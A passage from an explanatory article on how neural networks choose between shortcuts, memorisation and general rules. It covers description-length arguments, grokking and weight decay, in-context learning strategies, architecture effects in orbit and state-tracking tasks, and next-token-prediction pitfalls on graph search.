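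$$J(p) = L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits that describe the rule $p$. Each term of the sum is the number of bits needed to give the label $y_i$ to someone who has the input $x_i$ and knows what probability the rule assigns to each label.

Suppose the labels are "yes" and "no" equally often. A shortcut takes 10 bits to send and is right 90% of the time, so corrections take another $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469$ bits per example. The exact rule takes 1,000 bits to send and needs no corrections. Memorisation, which amounts to sending the bare list of labels, takes one bit per example.

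| Examples | List of labels | Shortcut | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14.7 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 56.9 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 479 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,417 | 1,000 |

The list is shortest for up to 18 examples. The shortcut is then shortest until about 2,110 examples, when its corrections add up to the 990 bits it initially saved over the exact rule. If the shortcut were right 99% of the time, the exact rule would become shorter only after about 12,250 examples. A shortcut that is never wrong takes 10 bits however many examples there are, so the exact rule never becomes shorter with more data of the same kind. The digits that always matched the vehicles below them were a shortcut of this sort.

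Gradient descent doesn't calculate code lengths, so this account needs testing on real networks. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. To estimate a feature's code length, they trained networks on that feature alone with more and more examples, and added up how far the loss on new examples exceeded its final value. A feature that a network learns from few examples therefore has a short code length.

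In the first experiment, a digit's shape always determined its label, and its colour matched the label 75% of the time. Networks trained on little data relied on colour, and those trained on more data relied on shape.

In the second experiment, more data made the networks less reliable. The images came from two groups of equal size in which the colours had opposite meanings, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers also reversed 15% of the labels, which limited any rule based on the digit to 85% accuracy. A strip of pixels at the edge of each image contained one of 50 patterns belonging to its group. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the group and then read the label from the colour without error. Networks relied mainly on the digit when trained on moderate amounts of data, but switched to the patterns when trained on more. The patterns don't help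 with images from a new source.

Across many versions of the two experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This is good evidence that a feature's accuracy and the difficulty of learning it together determine when these networks switch. But the theory doesn't predict how hard each feature is to learn, which was measured by training the same kind of network on each feature separately. The networks also shifted gradually where the theory predicts a sudden change, and the tests covered only toy images.

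### A million steps to learn division

Marty and colleagues varied the number of examples, but a network can also switch to a general rule while its training set stays the same. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered this in *Grokking*, where they trained small transformers to complete tables of operations such as division modulo 97, in which only the remainder after dividing by 97 matters. Each number was an arbitrary symbol that gave the network no information about its size. One network trained on half the table got nearly all of those problems right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until 100,000 steps and approached full accuracy only near a million. Generalising long after fitting the training examples is called grokking.

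Smaller training sets made the delay longer. On a task about rearranging five objects, when the networks trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. For a few operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, the networks memorised the training data but did not generalise within the available time, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what changes inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible additions modulo 113. In this arithmetic, 90 plus 30 is 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. At first the network memorised the training answers, which did not help it answer the other 70%.

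The finished network adds angles on several circles, much like the method that Zhou and colleagues found in language models. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a + b - c)\right), \qquad k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52.$$

For $90 + 30$, all five cosines equal 1 at the correct answer, 7, so its total score is 5 when they are weighted equally. The first cosine alone would barely separate 7 from 15, which scores 0.998 on it. With all five cosines, 15 scores only 1.4.

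Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the outputs. Removing any one of the five waves raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. The network therefore uses these waves to get its answers.

They also removed the waves at earlier points in training. During the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set), the network fitted its training examples without them. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, removing the waves made the network increasingly worse on the training examples, although the training and test losses stayed flat with the waves left in. The test loss fell suddenly only after that, as the network's weights shrank and the memorised answers disappeared. So the general method had been forming for about 8,000 epochs before the test loss fell. The researchers could detect this only because they already knew which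 waves the finished network would use.

### Why smaller weights favour the rule

These networks trained with weight decay, which makes every weight slightly smaller at each step. It corresponds to adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

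Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why weight decay could favour a general rule. They use "circuit" for a mechanism inside the network that computes answers. Even when every training answer is correct, a network can lower its loss by raising the scores of the right answers, but this usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with a smaller weight norm. If a memorising circuit needs a norm of 20 where a general one needs 10, its penalty is four times as large, because the penalty grows with the square of the norm. Gradient descent can then lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one.

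The delay also requires the general circuit to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues simulated two lookup tables of adjustable strength, one general and one memorised, and got the usual grokking curve when the general table was more efficient but slower to learn. The test loss fell along with the training loss when both tables were equally quick to learn, and it never fell when the general table was less efficient.

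Efficiency also depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit needs a larger weight norm for every extra example, while a general circuit already handles it. The two are equally efficient at what Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. To check this, they trained networks on random labels, which only memorisation can fit, and found that larger training sets required a larger norm for the same scores. For networks using the general circuit, the required norm did not depend on training set size.

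This theory predicts that a network can also lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table for addition modulo 113 and then continued training on only part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy dropped from near 100% to near zero, even though the network already answered every remaining example correctly. They called this ungrokking. The threshold size was the same for different strengths of weight decay. The theory predicts this because $\alpha$ scales the penalty on norm equally for both circuits.

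A network trained near the critical size might end up with a mixture of memorised cases and the general rule. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, which they describe as somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. That puts the critical size below about 12% of the table. At least six networks ended with middling test accuracy, including one at 83%. Ungrokking is stronger evidence for the theory, because the theory doesn't strictly require these mixtures and Varma and colleagues guess that many of these networks would have generalised fully with more training.

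### Does the norm have to fall?

Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay, so circuit efficiency under weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent alone may also favour efficient circuits, though more weakly.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argued in *Omnigrok* that networks can fit the training data at many weight norms but generalise only within a limited range. A network that starts with very large weights memorises quickly, but its weights then take a long time to shrink into that range. Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. In support of this view, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width but with different designs and settings all generalised at similar norms, with a spread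 of about 15% around the average.

But *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weight norm rose continuously. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports grokking with penalties that favour sparse weights or weight matrices with few independent directions. So grokking doesn't require a falling norm in general, though a falling norm may well control the timing in networks trained with ordinary weight decay.

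Another explanation is that a network first fits the data with features close to its random starting ones, and only later learns features suited to the task. This can happen without weight decay. The explanation is compatible with the growth of the five waves in Nanda and colleagues' network, but it doesn't identify what made the new features preferable.

Grokking may not depend on anything specific to neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict from similarities between examples. They suggest that it could occur in any model where both complexity and error guide the search for a solution. The two-part code describes the same balance between complexity and error, but it does not describe how long the search takes.

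Grokking is harder to identify in language model pretraining. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that a model usually sees each text only about once, so it has no long period of training on examples it has already fitted. The texts also come from many sources, and the model may learn different skills at different times.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) divides grammar tests by the model's exposure to related material in its training text. In models with 35 to 130 million weights, accuracy rose first on the more familiar tests for all five grammatical patterns studied. This shows delayed generalisation, but it is weaker evidence that a rule replaced memorised answers, because a model could also learn a rule for common words first and gradually extend it to rare ones. The models are also very small by current standards.

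### From memorised cases to shortcuts

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, extend the norm explanation to shortcuts. They assume that a network first reaches a shortcut solution with squared norm $V_{\text{sc}}$, and that a solution based on deep structure has a smaller squared norm $V_{\text{st}}$. If weight decay shrinks the squared norm by a fraction $\gamma$ at each step, the transition takes a time proportional to

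$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{V_{\text{sc}}}{V_{\text{st}}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.0001$, a tenfold reduction takes about 23,000 steps and a hundredfold reduction about 46,000. The theory predicts that a network will keep using its shortcut if weight decay is too weak and fail to learn if weight decay is too strong. At intermediate strengths, the network should stop using the shortcut after a delay.

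The assumption that a shortcut has a larger weight norm than a general rule is doubtful. Memorising thousands of unrelated answers takes large weights, but a shortcut is often an easy feature that a network could use with small ones, so weight decay might favour the shortcut. Truong and Truong argue that shortcuts need large weights on a few features, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe the shortcut as the solution with the lower norm.

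Truong and Truong's experiments only partly support the theory. They put coloured borders around the CIFAR-10 photographs, with a colour that matched the class 95% of the time, and then tested the networks on photographs without borders. A six-layer network scored 58% to 69% with weak weight decay, 55% to 58% with intermediate and 26% to 44% with strong, so it did best where the theory predicts that the shortcut should persist. A larger network did best at the intermediate setting, scoring 78%, compared with 74% at the weaker setting and 75% at the stronger one. The predicted relationship between weight decay and delay did not hold on these photographs. Truong and Truong report that it holds for modular arithmetic, but leave the details to another paper.

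On photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst group stayed between 7% and 9% at every strength of weight decay. Truong and Truong attribute this to the solutions not differing clearly in norm. They may be right, but that makes the theory hard to use for prediction unless a developer can measure the difference beforehand.

The shortcut's reliability had a much clearer effect. Accuracy without borders was 78% when the border colour matched the class half the time, but fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes, when it always matched. The two-part code predicts this without any assumption about norms, because only exceptions make a shortcut's code long.

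### When a reliable shortcut helps

Adding as many exceptions as possible can make things worse, as Chou and Hoang (2026) found on one task in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. Small transformers received five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and had to decide whether the sum was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. Chou and Hoang varied how often this shortcut gave the right answer in training, then tested the networks on examples where it was always wrong. The table gives the share of 30 training runs that reached 100% on this test at some point.

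| Shortcut right in training | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

At 50%, the shortcut is useless, and the larger networks never found the rule. At 90%, they first learned the shortcut and then, in most runs, replaced it with the rule.

Chou and Hoang explain this by shortcut saturation. As in gradient starvation, the examples that fit the shortcut soon produce almost no gradient, so further learning comes mostly from the exceptions. In the two-layer networks, the gradient from the exceptions was about 17 times as large as the gradient from the other examples by the end of training. The ratio was about 9 in the one-layer networks, which kept using the shortcut, so a large gradient from the exceptions isn't enough if the network can't use it.

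This evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't change the gradients directly. The shortcut may also have helped in a simpler way, because using it requires a network to encode whether a number is odd or even, and the full rule requires this for all five numbers. Learning to detect a coloured border doesn't help a network recognise an animal in this way.

Balanced data were not always harmful. With numbers from 0 to 10, all ten two-layer, two-head runs succeeded even when the shortcut was useless. The benefit of a second layer disappeared in a version based on remainders after division by 3, where a one-layer network had the highest success rate. Success was sometimes temporary. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer runs reached 100% on the original task, but 15 of them later went back to using the shortcut.

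### From stored tasks to a general method

A network that learns many tasks at once can also either store them or generalise. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this for in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each training sequence contained input-output pairs related by $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise. The list of coefficients $w$ was hidden from the model and came from a fixed pool, in which each list counted as one task.

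A transformer could memorise the pool of training tasks, compare the examples in a sequence with each stored task and average the predictions of those that fit. It could also estimate the coefficients $w$ directly with ridge regression, which fits the examples while keeping the coefficients small. Ridge regression works for tasks outside the pool. When the pool was small, the transformers behaved as if they had memorised it and failed on new tasks. Above a threshold number of tasks, they behaved like ridge regression and could solve new ones.

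For sequences from the training pool, the memorising strategy gives the lowest possible expected loss, even when the pool is very large. The transformers that generalised had therefore learned a strategy with a slightly higher loss.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* as a tradeoff between loss and complexity. They model a transformer's behaviour as an average of the two strategies, weighted by how well each predicts the data and how complex it is. As training continues, predictive accuracy matters more relative to complexity. This model predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without access to the transformers' parameters.

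Here the general method takes fewer bits to describe but makes a few errors, while the stored pool takes more bits and is exact. Longer training can therefore replace generalisation with memorisation, the reverse of grokking. Suppose the general method takes 1,000 bits to describe and each stored task takes 100. With 100 tasks, the pool takes 9,000 bits more than the general method. If it saves 1 bit per sequence, it makes up the difference after 9,000 sequences. With 1,000 tasks, the pool takes 99,000 bits more, and because the tasks now cover the possibilities more densely, knowing the exact pool might save only 0.1 bits per sequence. The switch then comes after 990,000 sequences, 110 times as many, although there are only ten times as many tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise found that the time before transformers switched to memorisation grew more than proportionally with the number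 of tasks.

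## What architecture and model size change

Vafa and colleagues' orbit transformer predicted planets' positions accurately, but its force predictions did not follow Newton's law. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem but changed how the network receives positions and how many earlier positions it can use. Both changes affected what a probe could read from the network.

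### Seven thousand unrelated places

Vafa and colleagues gave their transformer each coordinate as a token. They divided the range from −50 to 50 AU (1 AU is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun) into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU wide and with its own token. For every token, a transformer stores a list of numbers called an embedding, which starts out random. The embeddings of neighbouring bins are therefore as unrelated at first as those of bins at opposite ends of the range, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

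Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the trained network's embeddings and recovered each coordinate with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, that still leaves a typical error of about 10.8 AU, roughly twice Jupiter's distance from the Sun. A circular orbit broke up into four loose clusters in the embeddings.

They call this poor map a deal breaker, because the force depends on distance. This seems too strong. The network predicted the next position almost perfectly, so it must have distinguished nearby bins somehow, perhaps in a non-linear form or in later layers. Their own training runs are better evidence that the number of bins matters. They trained small transformers on points along sine waves, with $V$ bins and $D$ training tokens, and found

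$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}.$$

Doubling the number of bins makes the unexplained share 2.5 times as large, and making up for this takes about 2.2 times as much data. Fewer bins improve the map but make the predictions coarser.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby places have similar inputs from the start. The network forecasts many steps by using its own predictions as inputs, so small errors build up. Tokens keep every prediction within a fixed range, but continuous coordinates can drift out of it, and some simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues reduced the drift by adding random noise to the input positions during training while keeping the true next position as the target, which taught the network to correct errors in its inputs. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates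 gave better forecasts than the best choice of bins at every training set size. Without noise, tokens could do better on large training sets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues preferred them.

### An ellipse or a force

Even with continuous coordinates, the network did not encode forces precisely until Liu and colleagues shortened its attention window, the number of past positions it can use. Under Newton's laws, the last two positions are nearly enough to calculate the next one:

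$$r_{i+1} \approx 2r_i - r_{i-1} + (\Delta t)^2 a(r_i), \qquad a(r) = -\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert^3}.$$

Here $a$ is the acceleration due to gravity, in units where the sun's pull has strength 1. Suppose a planet is in a circular orbit of radius 1, with time steps of 0.2. If it was at $(0.980, -0.199)$ and is now at $(1, 0)$, continuing in a straight line would take it to $(1.020, 0.199)$. Gravity subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives $(0.980, 0.199)$, correct to three decimal places. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to compute something close to the force.

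A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue along it, which is closer to Kepler's description of the planets. Liu and colleagues trained networks with each window and fitted linear probes for the force and for the ellipse's size, shape and orientation. The table gives the probes' approximate $R^2$.

| Attention window | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
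| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer window also made better forecasts. Liu and colleagues think this is because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. A developer who chose the window by its prediction error would therefore choose 100 positions and get a network that fits an ellipse. Choosing 2 requires already knowing part of the law, namely that it needs only two positions.

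The ellipse is also a correct description of these orbits. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a post about the experiments, Liu argues that several world models can fit a single task equally well. He suggests training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems where no ellipse fits, or restricting some attention heads to recent positions. He advises against strictly limiting how far back a model can attend for tasks such as video generation, which require consistency over long periods.

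All the evidence for the two solutions comes from linear probes, which are weaker evidence here than they seem. Rearranging the equation above gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions, so a linear probe can recover the components of the force from any network that linearly encodes its last two positions and its prediction. Recovering the strength of the force is better evidence, because the strength is not a weighted sum of positions. The probes also don't show whether the network with the longer window uses the ellipse it encodes. The sun had the same mass in every orbit, so the network never had to infer masses, which Vafa and colleagues' force test required.

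Repeating that force test on the network with a window of 2 would be a stronger check, but nobody seems to have published this. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, but they kept the tokens and the long window. They fine-tuned each network on 25 force values per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between its predicted force and the true one, where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.337 for an ordinary transformer and 0.544 for one that predicted positions relative to the star and had an extra training loss on how its activations changed over time. When they doubled the star's mass without further training, the scores fell to 0.271 and 0.413. A cosine of 0.544 means an angle of about 57°, which is poor for a force that simply points from the planet to the star. The results also come from a single pretraining run of each network.

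Christou and colleagues got better forecasts when they built geometry into the network. They added a small component that uses the distances and relative motions of the bodies, so that rotating the whole system rotates its proposed movements in the same way. On rotated systems, the average squared error was 0.113, compared with 0.241 for a general-purpose component with almost exactly the same number of weights. On the standard test, the geometric component cut the error of the relative-position network by about two thirds, but it made the motion less physical in one respect, because the predicted planets' angular momentum, which stays constant in a real orbit, drifted more than before.

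### Counting instead of keeping track

A limit on how many steps a network can perform in a row can also determine which method it learns. Suppose a network reads a string of zeros and ones and must output, after each digit, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. For 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct outputs are odd, odd, even, odd. The network could keep a running answer and reverse it at every 1, or it could count the ones and then check whether the count is odd.

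Updating the answer digit by digit takes 100 successive steps for 100 digits, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than 100. It can count the ones in a single layer. An attention head that weights every digit so far equally computes the proportion of ones, and multiplying that by the number of digits gives the count. The rest of the layer then has to turn the count into "odd" or "even".

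*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied this for automata, which are systems with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. It proved that a transformer can always track an automaton with far fewer layers than steps, by combining steps in pairs. If each step rearranges five objects, for instance, two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to a single one, so a hundred steps become 50, then 25, and after seven rounds only one remains. For some automata, including the odd-even example, a constant number of layers is enough for any number of steps, but it is not enough for rearranging five objects unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

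Transformers with 1 to 16 layers were trained on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 steps. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind, although training was unstable.

Liu, Ash and colleagues call any method with far fewer layers than steps a shortcut, even if it is always right. Counting was also a shortcut in the usual sense, because in practice it failed outside the training data. A network of ReLU units needs another bend in its output each time the answer switches between odd and even. Beyond the last bend the output continues in a straight line, so the network has to learn the answer for each count from examples. Fewer than two in 100,000 random strings of 100 digits contain more than 70 ones, so training on them provides almost no examples of higher counts.

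The transformers' accuracy fell when the test strings contained a different proportion of ones, and it dropped sharply on longer strings. Varying the position numbers during training helped with length but did not solve the problem. An LSTM, a recurrent network, remained perfect on both tests. It also learned to track five objects when the training data showed only a few of the intermediate states, while transformers sometimes failed. But transformers are much faster to train, because they can process a whole training sequence at once, while an LSTM has to process the items one after another.

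### Loops and written steps

A transformer can also perform more steps by writing down each intermediate state and reading it back. When Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers to do this, with attention that favoured recent items, the networks were perfect on longer strings too.

Writing out the steps worked much worse in *PAR* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The models had to track five objects in five boxes while each move swapped two objects or did nothing. An answer counted only if all five boxes were right, so guessing succeeds about 0.8% of the time. Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model with half a billion weights, on sequences of up to 32 moves. When it wrote out every state, it was perfect on sequences of that length but no better than guessing on 256 moves, possibly because it still had to find each move in a prompt much longer than any it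 was fine-tuned on. Attention that favours recent items makes this easier.

A looped transformer worked better. It applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can perform more steps without more weights. Its 24 layers form three groups of eight, and the middle group repeats once per move. This model averaged 95.5% on 512 moves, 16 times the longest training sequence, compared with 55.7% reported for an earlier looped design.

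Looping alone was not enough. Wang and colleagues used an easier version of the task that asked about one box, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They trained on sequences of up to 16 moves, and the table shows accuracy on longer ones.

| Model | 32 moves | 64 moves | 128 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, no loops | 19% | 20% | 17% |
| Written steps | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| Loops, final answers only | 55% | 20% | 25% |
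| Loops, with a target for each loop | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

The successful model was trained to give the state after one move on the first loop, the state after two moves on the second, and so on. Wang and colleagues also kept the activations at a constant size from loop to loop. Without this, the models failed at little more than twice the training length. The loops therefore let the network track the state for longer, but only with suitable training. Even then, a few extra loops after the last move ruined the answer.

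Looped transformers can also learn to work step by step when training scores only the final answer. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small ones to follow chains of up to 11 relations through an invented network of facts, such as finding the founder of a person's employer. In one design, the model stored its current place in the chain at the position where it would give the answer, and its attention moved on by one relation with each loop. When they replaced that stored place with one from another example, the model applied the next relation to the replacement, even in chains longer than those used in training. This is direct evidence that the model used the intermediate states.

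In longer chains, the stored states became less reliable and the models rarely corrected their errors. A model could also get the right answer without going through every step. In one of Liang and colleagues' tasks, each step multiplies a running number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Whenever an input is 0, the result is 1 regardless of what came before, so a model could skip the earlier steps.

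### Hidden digits and noisy labels

Architecture also affects which features a network can find. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. The input was a string of $d$ binary digits, and the label depended on whether a hidden half of the digits contained an odd number of ones. Longer strings make the relevant digits harder to find. Paren also reversed some labels at random, which made the feature less predictive.

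The transformers handled wrong labels better than the MLPs did. They tended to learn either the rule or nothing, while the MLPs often memorised the wrong labels. The MLPs handled longer strings better. With correct labels and 10,000 training steps, they reliably learned 16-digit strings from 8,000 examples and 22-digit strings from 80,000.

More training examples could lower transformers' accuracy. The table gives their accuracy on training examples and then on new ones, for 18-digit strings with correct labels. Guessing gives 50%.

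| Training examples | 10,000 steps | About 320 passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% → 54% | 82% → 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% → 76% | 87% → 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% → 55% | 79% → 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% → 50% | 100% → 100% |

The transformers memorised the training set when trained on 2,400 examples for 10,000 steps. With 80,000 examples, they had not begun to fit the training set after 10,000 steps, but they learned the rule perfectly when trained for ten times as long. The larger set therefore contained enough information to learn the rule, but the networks needed more training.

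These results compare two complete training setups, so they do not isolate the effect of architecture. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the MLPs. They also trained with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units. Both methods discourage memorisation, so they could explain some of the transformers' tolerance of wrong labels.

### More weights, or more of something else

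Besides having more weights, larger models often have more layers, and their developers often train them on more data and for longer. In Paren's most striking comparison, a wider transformer trained on 30 times as much data for twice as many steps did worse than the original. But each training example appeared only about 21 times instead of 320, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of width.

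The sine-wave experiments come closer to varying only the number of weights. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues kept the number of layers fixed and changed the length of the embeddings. The map of positions improved as embeddings grew to about 8 numbers, but hardly improved after that. With 7,000 bins, going from 32 numbers to 768 made little difference and may have made the map worse, while cutting the bins to 128 greatly improved it. The researchers write in a plain-language summary of *From Kepler to Newton* that the key is not more data or larger models. Their results support this for embedding size, but more data consistently improved the map.

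Extra weights did not help much with tracking objects either. Wang and colleagues gave one model four separate copies of its middle layers, for a total of 48 layers, and trained it on the same data for the same number of steps. It still failed before the sequences reached twice the training length. Ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights averaged 22%, 21% and 18% accuracy on 256 moves, where guessing gives 20%. These models also have different numbers of layers, but none had nearly enough to handle one move per layer.

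In other cases, a larger network dropped a shortcut that a smaller one kept. Chou and Hoang's two-layer transformers often did this when learning whether a sum was odd or even, and also when the shortcut was to check the first number instead of the largest. When that second shortcut gave the right answer in 90% of the training examples, 77% of the runs with two layers and two heads learned to check the largest number, compared with 3% to 7% of one-layer runs.

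Networks that dropped the shortcut also attended less to the largest number. One-layer networks that relied on that number gave it nearly 99% of their attention. In two-layer, two-head networks, its share was 22% in the runs that found the rule and 62% in those that did not. But a second layer adds both weights and another processing step, and this comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered. Testing a wider one-layer network with the same total number of weights would help to separate them.

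More capacity can also make a shortcut easier to keep, because a large network can memorise the exceptions, while a smaller one has to find the rule or keep making errors. Chou and Hoang cite 2020 work by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues on why having more weights than the training data require can increase reliance on misleading correlations. A one-layer network did best in Chou and Hoang's own task, which used remainders after division by 3, but they do not show that memorisation was the cause.

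## How the prediction target changes what is learned

Wang and colleagues' looped transformers could track objects over long sequences only when training gave them a target for every loop. A network can therefore learn different things from the same data, depending on what it must predict and what it can see while predicting it.

### Seeing the answer so far

Developers usually train language models with teacher forcing. When the network predicts a token, it receives the true tokens before it and not its own earlier predictions. For a prompt $p$ and an answer with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the loss is

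$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(r_i \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

Teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding tokens during training, lets a transformer train on every position in a text at once. But Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that it can also remove the need to plan.

Their example is a star graph, in which several arms lead out from a start node. In the five-arm version, each arm has four nodes beyond the start. The prompt lists the 20 connections in random order, then gives the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. The answer is the path between them. Suppose this path is 7, 31, 88, 14, 52. Five connections lead out from node 7, so choosing 31 requires knowing which arm ends at 52. After that, each node before the goal has only one connection leading out. A network that has received 31 as part of the true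 answer can find the connection that starts at 31 and read off 88 without using the goal.

A network that follows connections in this way and guesses the first step has a loss of $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ on that step and almost zero on the other three. It gets 80% of the steps right when given the true path, but reaches the goal only 20% of the time when it has to write the path itself.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 such graphs with randomly numbered nodes, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. One was GPT-2 Large, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and the other two started from random weights. The table shows how often each network wrote the whole path correctly.

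| Training method | Small transformer | Mamba | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path in normal order | 19.1% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| Path in reverse order | 100% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Path hidden from the input | 0% | 0% | 99.0% |

When given the first node of a random arm, the networks trained in normal order followed that arm to the end at least 99.5% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

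Reversing the path makes the task easy because only one connection leads into each node on the way back from the goal. The third method keeps every node of the path as a target but replaces the path in the input with blank tokens. With this method, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first and worked back towards the start. The smaller networks couldn't fit the training data.

Training GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node gave 18.9%, so the easy steps do more than distract the network. To find the first node, 31, a network can start at 52 and look up 14, then 88, then 31. Nodes 14 and 88 are useful targets for learning this search, but they contribute almost no gradient once the network can predict them by following connections from the start, as in gradient starvation. The first node alone gives little guidance, because a search with one wrong look-up predicts it no better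 than chance. If each of the three look-ups could be any of ten operations, there would be 1,000 combinations to try. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the number would be far smaller for a network that tends to repeat the same operation.

### How far ahead a network can search

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained networks to predict only the first node. A small transformer trained from random weights solved most graphs whose arms had three nodes, but failed with four or more. The shortest arms in Bachmann and Nagarajan's earlier experiments had four nodes, so their complete failure is consistent with this result, although Xu, Jettkant and Ruis present the two as contradictory.

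Larger models did only a little better. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five nodes after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached seven with a few examples in its prompt and its written reasoning turned off. The standard for success was low, because a model only had to do significantly better than guessing for at least one number of arms.

Large models trained only on arms of six, seven or eight nodes never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-node arms could solve graphs with arms of up to eight. These models could therefore do a longer search than they could learn from the first node alone. When training included the written steps of the backward search, models learned to handle 20 nodes within 20 weight updates. Xu and colleagues also cite work in which small transformers learned to search at least 15 steps ahead from a mixture of short and long problems.

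In an online FAQ about the original paper, Nagarajan agrees that mixing path lengths should solve the task, and that the striking failure requires paths that don't branch, unlike ordinary language. He is still concerned that next-token training may waste information already in the data. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) likewise attributes the failure to excess supervision and reports several training changes that let ordinary language models solve the task.

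### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction adds output layers that predict tokens further ahead. Gloeckle and colleagues introduced the standard version in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024). If the network predicts $k$ tokens from each position, the loss at position $t$ is

$$L_t = -\frac{\log P_1(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) + \dots + \log P_k(x_{t+k} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)}{k},$$

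where $P_m$ is the prediction from the output layer for the $m$th token ahead. The training loss is the average of $L_t$ over all positions. After training, the model can still write one token at a time with the first output layer.

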